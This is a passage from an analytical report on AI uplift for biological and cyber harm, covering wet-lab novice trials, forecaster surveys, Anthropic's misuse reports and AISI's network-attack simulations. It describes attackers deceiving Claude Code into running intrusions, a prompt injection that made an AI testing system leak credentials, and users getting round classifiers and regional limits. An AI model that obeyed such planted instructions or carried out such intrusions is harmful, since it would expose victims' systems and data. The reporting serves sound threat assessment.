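Still, these results contrast sharply with those of computer-based tests, in which Zhang and colleagues found that models from the same period made novices several times as accurate on biology questions and computer tasks. How people used the models may partly explain the difference. In Active Site's trial, 40 percent of the group with models never uploaded an image to one, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without models became more convinced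 that models would have helped.

### What forecasters expected

Most forecasters expected the models to do better than they did. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet-only group and 27 percent of the group with models would complete the core tasks.

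Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8 and 16 percent. Virologists predicted 30 and 40 percent, so they greatly overestimated how well novices would do even without AI. Specialists may forget how hard their work is for beginners, though 17 virologists are too few to establish this.

Sixty-five of the forecasters took a second survey after learning the results. It asked how likely humans were to cause an outbreak in 2028, accidentally or deliberately, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

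Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how their estimates would change if a later trial found success rates of 25 percent with models and 5 percent without. The median estimate for the outbreak rose only to 0.7 percent. Forecasters thus treated laboratory skill as an important barrier but far from the only one. They expected that if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, just 7 percent of the group with models would complete the core tasks.

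### A second look at the failures

That forecast may be too low if bad advice from the 2025 models held people back. In the DNA assembly task, participants first had to work out on a computer which pieces of DNA to join and how. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. Hong and colleagues counted 56 of those requests as correct, yet only 12 people completed the task. Laboratory technique therefore looked like the main obstacle.

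Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and chat logs for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND. They found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method to join them. Of the remaining 29, whose approach could have worked, 12 (41 percent) succeeded.

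So 31 of the 48 people who requested materials but failed would have failed no matter how good their technique was. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice, especially when participants asked poor questions. They say that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, and that future trials could therefore find more uplift.

Of the 29 people who found a workable approach in 2025, 12 (41 percent) succeeded and 17 failed. If all 60 had used a workable approach and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 people with models would have completed the task, or 32 percent, compared with 18 percent of the internet-only group. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable approach may also have been better in the laboratory.

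This reanalysis of DNA assembly reinterprets existing trial results after the fact. It covers one of the three core tasks, and a participant who used the wrong pieces may have misunderstood good advice. Even so, it supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that novices cannot spot a model's errors, and it suggests that this part of the barrier will shrink as models make fewer errors. It does not explain why more than 80 percent of both groups failed at virus production.

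### The missing trials

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models, or any laboratory trial of how much models help experts. Active Site says it plans to repeat its work and has suggested extending it to doctoral students. Experts may gain less from a model than novices do, but they can ask better questions and recognise bad advice, and may need less help to become dangerous.

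Righetti, who worked on the Active Site trial, writes in a post for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when the task is new research instead of an established procedure. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. He proposes running a trial about every six months, and thinks finding people who can run the trials is a bigger problem than funding them.

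## Reported misuse and simulated cyberattacks

The best-known real cyberattack in this dispute is from 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company noticed suspicious activity that September and traced it, with "high confidence", to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

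### An espionage campaign and its critics

People chose the targets, built software that could run Claude Code with little supervision, and gave it a false explanation of the work's purpose. Claude then looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems, collected passwords, and extracted and sorted private data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

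The share of the work done by AI does not measure uplift. If attackers would otherwise do everything by hand and AI takes over a share s, the same people can run at most 1/(1 − s) times as many campaigns, or five times as many at 80 percent and ten times at 90 percent. But hackers have long had programs that scan networks and guess passwords. The gain is smaller if older software could have done much of what Claude did, and Anthropic's announcement does not distinguish that work from the rest.

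The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. These are traces of an attack, such as network addresses and files, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne made the same objection in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025), writing that without such traces defenders could not tell whether they had been victims too. He was not surprised by the story, because many steps of a break-in resemble ordinary programming, and he also pointed to the low success rate.

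Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the announcement a "marketing stunt". The Stack, a technology news site, quotes him as saying most organisations cannot manage passwords or software updates, and attackers already wreck them with simple scripts. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open source models regulated out of existence.

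A recent working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management had given specialists reason to be wary. It attributed about 80 percent of ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment, to AI. Beaumont and others objected that the paper had no good evidence for this, and the school withdrew it in 2025. The episode shows how easily a striking percentage can circulate before anyone checks it, though it has no bearing on whether Anthropic's account is true.

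The missing indicators were the most serious problem, because without them outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for what had happened. The complaint that the methods were familiar is weaker, since uplift can come from doing ordinary things faster and more cheaply. If defences are as poor as Card says, cheap labour could do a lot of damage. Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence and gains from seeming vigilant, but LeCun's employer also had an interest in the rules because it published open models.

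### What later evidence answers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) partly meets the demand for evidence. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and publishes domains, network addresses and other indicators for some of them. In one case, Russian espionage operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. One of their methods was to reach hotel guests through the wireless networks the guests used. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had described this activity in July 2026.

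Microsoft's account gives outside support to the claim that these attacks took place. It does not establish how much of the work AI did, and the new indicators come from later cases than the one Beaumont and Murray questioned.

Outsiders will often struggle to confirm how much AI contributed to an attack, because few people see the whole attack. An AI company sees what a user asks its model to do, but may not see what happens on the victim's computers. Investigators working for the victim see the intrusion, but often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a given command. The Stack points out that the security company Volexity did publish indicators when it reported on a China-linked group in October 2025. Volexity inferred that the group used language models from its nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of its campaigns, but said that no single piece of evidence could be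 conclusive.

Anthropic now largely agrees with its critics that the attackers used familiar methods. It writes that the attacks relied on stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails, and that none depended on an entirely new technique. But it argues that the economics have changed, because models now do the labour that used to set well-funded groups apart. One activist, apparently working alone, tracked 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. A criminal group went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

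These examples show striking speed and scale, but Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and nobody knows what the same people would have managed without AI. Several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. Calling the cases "familiar" also understates some of them. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had models search security products for unknown flaws, and one line of this work turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

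Some evidence relevant to LeCun's objection comes from outside the AI companies. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency said the attackers' tools work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run. It also said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", that the tools are noisy and so easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

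The European Commission confirmed that a cyberattack against it, detected on 22 October 2026, had involved a publicly available AI tool (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The attack reportedly disrupted its personnel systems for more than ten days. The Commission had found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand.

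It is less clear whether AI has increased the total number of attacks. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), software makers were fixing record numbers of flaws at the start of November, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. This is compatible with the marked rise that the NCSC reported three weeks later, because a count of AI-assisted attacks goes up when criminals start using AI, even if they attack no more often. To show that AI adds to the harm, investigators would need to see the total number of attacks, or the damage they do, grow by more than other causes explain.

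### How Anthropic rated 832 accounts

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3 percent) had used AI to write malicious software, which is preparation for an attack. Only 54 (6.5 percent) had used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers in a network the attacker has already entered.

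The company also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the next six. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the full study, explains that the score adds three parts: the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. The researchers added the parts because multiplying them would give zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score does not predict whether an attack would succeed, as they acknowledge. It also does not isolate uplift, since an account can score higher because its user is more dangerous, even if the model helped no more than before.

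The selection of accounts is a bigger problem. Guru and colleagues studied only people whom Anthropic had caught and whose activity it knew in enough detail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk offenders use the service in each half of the year. If the company catches 20 percent of both groups in the first half, higher-risk offenders make up 100 of the 300 caught, or 33 percent. If it catches 51 percent of the higher-risk offenders in the second half, but still 20 percent of the others, they make up 255 of 455, or 56 percent. The reported rise would appear even though the offenders had not changed.

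Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but they argue that behaviour changed too. As evidence, they cite users' increasing requests for help with work inside networks they had already entered. For example, searches for valid accounts inside a victim's systems rose by 8.9 percent, while phishing fell by 8.6 percent. These figures come from the same selected accounts, so improved detection could also have shifted them.

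The study is also not independent evidence for the 2025 espionage report, because Anthropic both investigated that campaign and gave it the maximum score of 100. The telecommunications company Verizon published some of the study's results in its annual report on data breaches, using analysis that Anthropic supplied.

The small share for lateral movement may mean that models were of limited use once an attacker was inside a network, or that attackers did this work with other tools or in accounts that Anthropic did not catch. The study also ends in March 2026, and models have since become much better at this kind of work.

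### A hardened network without defenders

The clearest evidence of that improvement comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way to break in.

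AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

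Modest gains at every step can take a model from never succeeding to succeeding regularly, as with biology protocols that have many places for a fatal mistake. Results from the security company Irregular also suggest a less abrupt change. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested models on real software and hardware, and success on hard challenges rose from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

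AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do without them and doesn't establish what a member of the public could get them to do. As Thesis9 notes, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error helped GPT-6.2 Astra by giving it extra access. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but these were all on one network, so they are limited evidence about other networks.

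The lack of defenders is the simulation's most important limitation for judging real attacks. The NCSC finds current AI attack tools easy to detect because they are noisy, but Zero Energy had nobody watching for them. Against an alert security team, the same model might fail or might learn to work more quietly, and the test cannot show which. The simulation is more realistic for the many smaller organisations that have nobody watching their networks at night.

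Safeguards also offer less protection than they might seem to. The NCSC attributes the low cost of current attacks partly to capable open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones, and Anthropic found attackers using stolen customer accounts. However, the attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases had not used its most capable models, so the abilities criminals have been using are still weaker than the strongest ones seen in tests.

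This makes the sceptics' point about familiar weaknesses less reassuring. The NCSC's November assessment described attackers using widely available tools against old flaws. In AISI's test a week later, models did original security research to find a way in. In response, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations that progress in the leading models changes the risk calculation for all of them.

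### When the victim has the AI

Real attackers also have to get the kind of access that the setup error provided, and sometimes they get it through a victim's own AI tools. In its September report, Anthropic describes a criminal who planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system. The system then disclosed the credentials it held, including keys to AI models from several providers. The criminal used the stolen keys to keep attacking that company and others. A follow-up campaign from the same infrastructure used similar methods to attack about 30 AI companies in four days.

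Criminals linked to the group ShinyHunters also stole AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

A company that adopts AI can become easier to steal from even if the attackers never use a model, and measurements of uplift don't capture this risk. In these cases the attackers did use AI, so the company's added vulnerability and the attackers' uplift can also combine.

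### Five biological cases

Anthropic's September report also describes five biological cases, which the company believes are the first of their kind that any private firm has made public. All five involved working scientists. One group wanted help with a grant application for research at a military institute on making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic's classifier, a program that screens requests for dangerous content, blocked these requests.

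Another scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers confined this work to older, weaker models, and Anthropic judged that those models gave mainly clerical help. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The other two scientists worked on venoms and toxins that might lead to medicines or to poisons.

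Anthropic does not claim that any of these users intended harm. The company was suspicious partly because they reached Claude from countries where it does not offer the service, and because one of them asked for deliberately vague descriptions of toxins in progress reports. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that hiding like this could be a sign of a secret weapons programme, but could equally mean that the scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. He noted that all the pathogens involved are current public health threats and that the US military also pays for research on infectious diseases. He said it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret programme.

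Most of the experiments test novices, but these five scientists had training, and some apparently had access to laboratories and materials that novices lack. By the logic of the chain, models can multiply such people's chances by less, but a smaller relative gain can still matter more. With invented numbers, tripling a novice's chance of success from 0.24 to 0.72 percent adds about half a percentage point, while raising an expert's from 50 to 55 percent adds five points. Far fewer people are experts, though, and the cases don't prove that any of the five wanted a weapon.

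The venom and toxin cases do show a weakness in safeguards designed around novices. The classifier let most of the work through because Anthropic had built it to keep novices from making known weapons. The company concludes that a classifier cannot determine the intentions of someone doing advanced research, and that only verified users should have access to the strongest biological abilities.

Novices may still be trying without appearing among the five cases. Anthropic picked the cases as illustrations, and several came to light partly because the users were evading its regional restrictions. A novice who asked a crude question and got a refusal might never become a case study, and one who used an open model on a private computer would not appear in Anthropic's records.

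For the same reason, detected cases cannot show how common misuse is. If Anthropic had found five real attempts, the total would be about ten if its methods caught half of all attempts, or about 500 if they caught one in a hundred. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth, and since the scientists' aims are unknown, the number of real attempts among the five could be zero. The company also checked 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and Anthropic did not say how many of the rest worried it.
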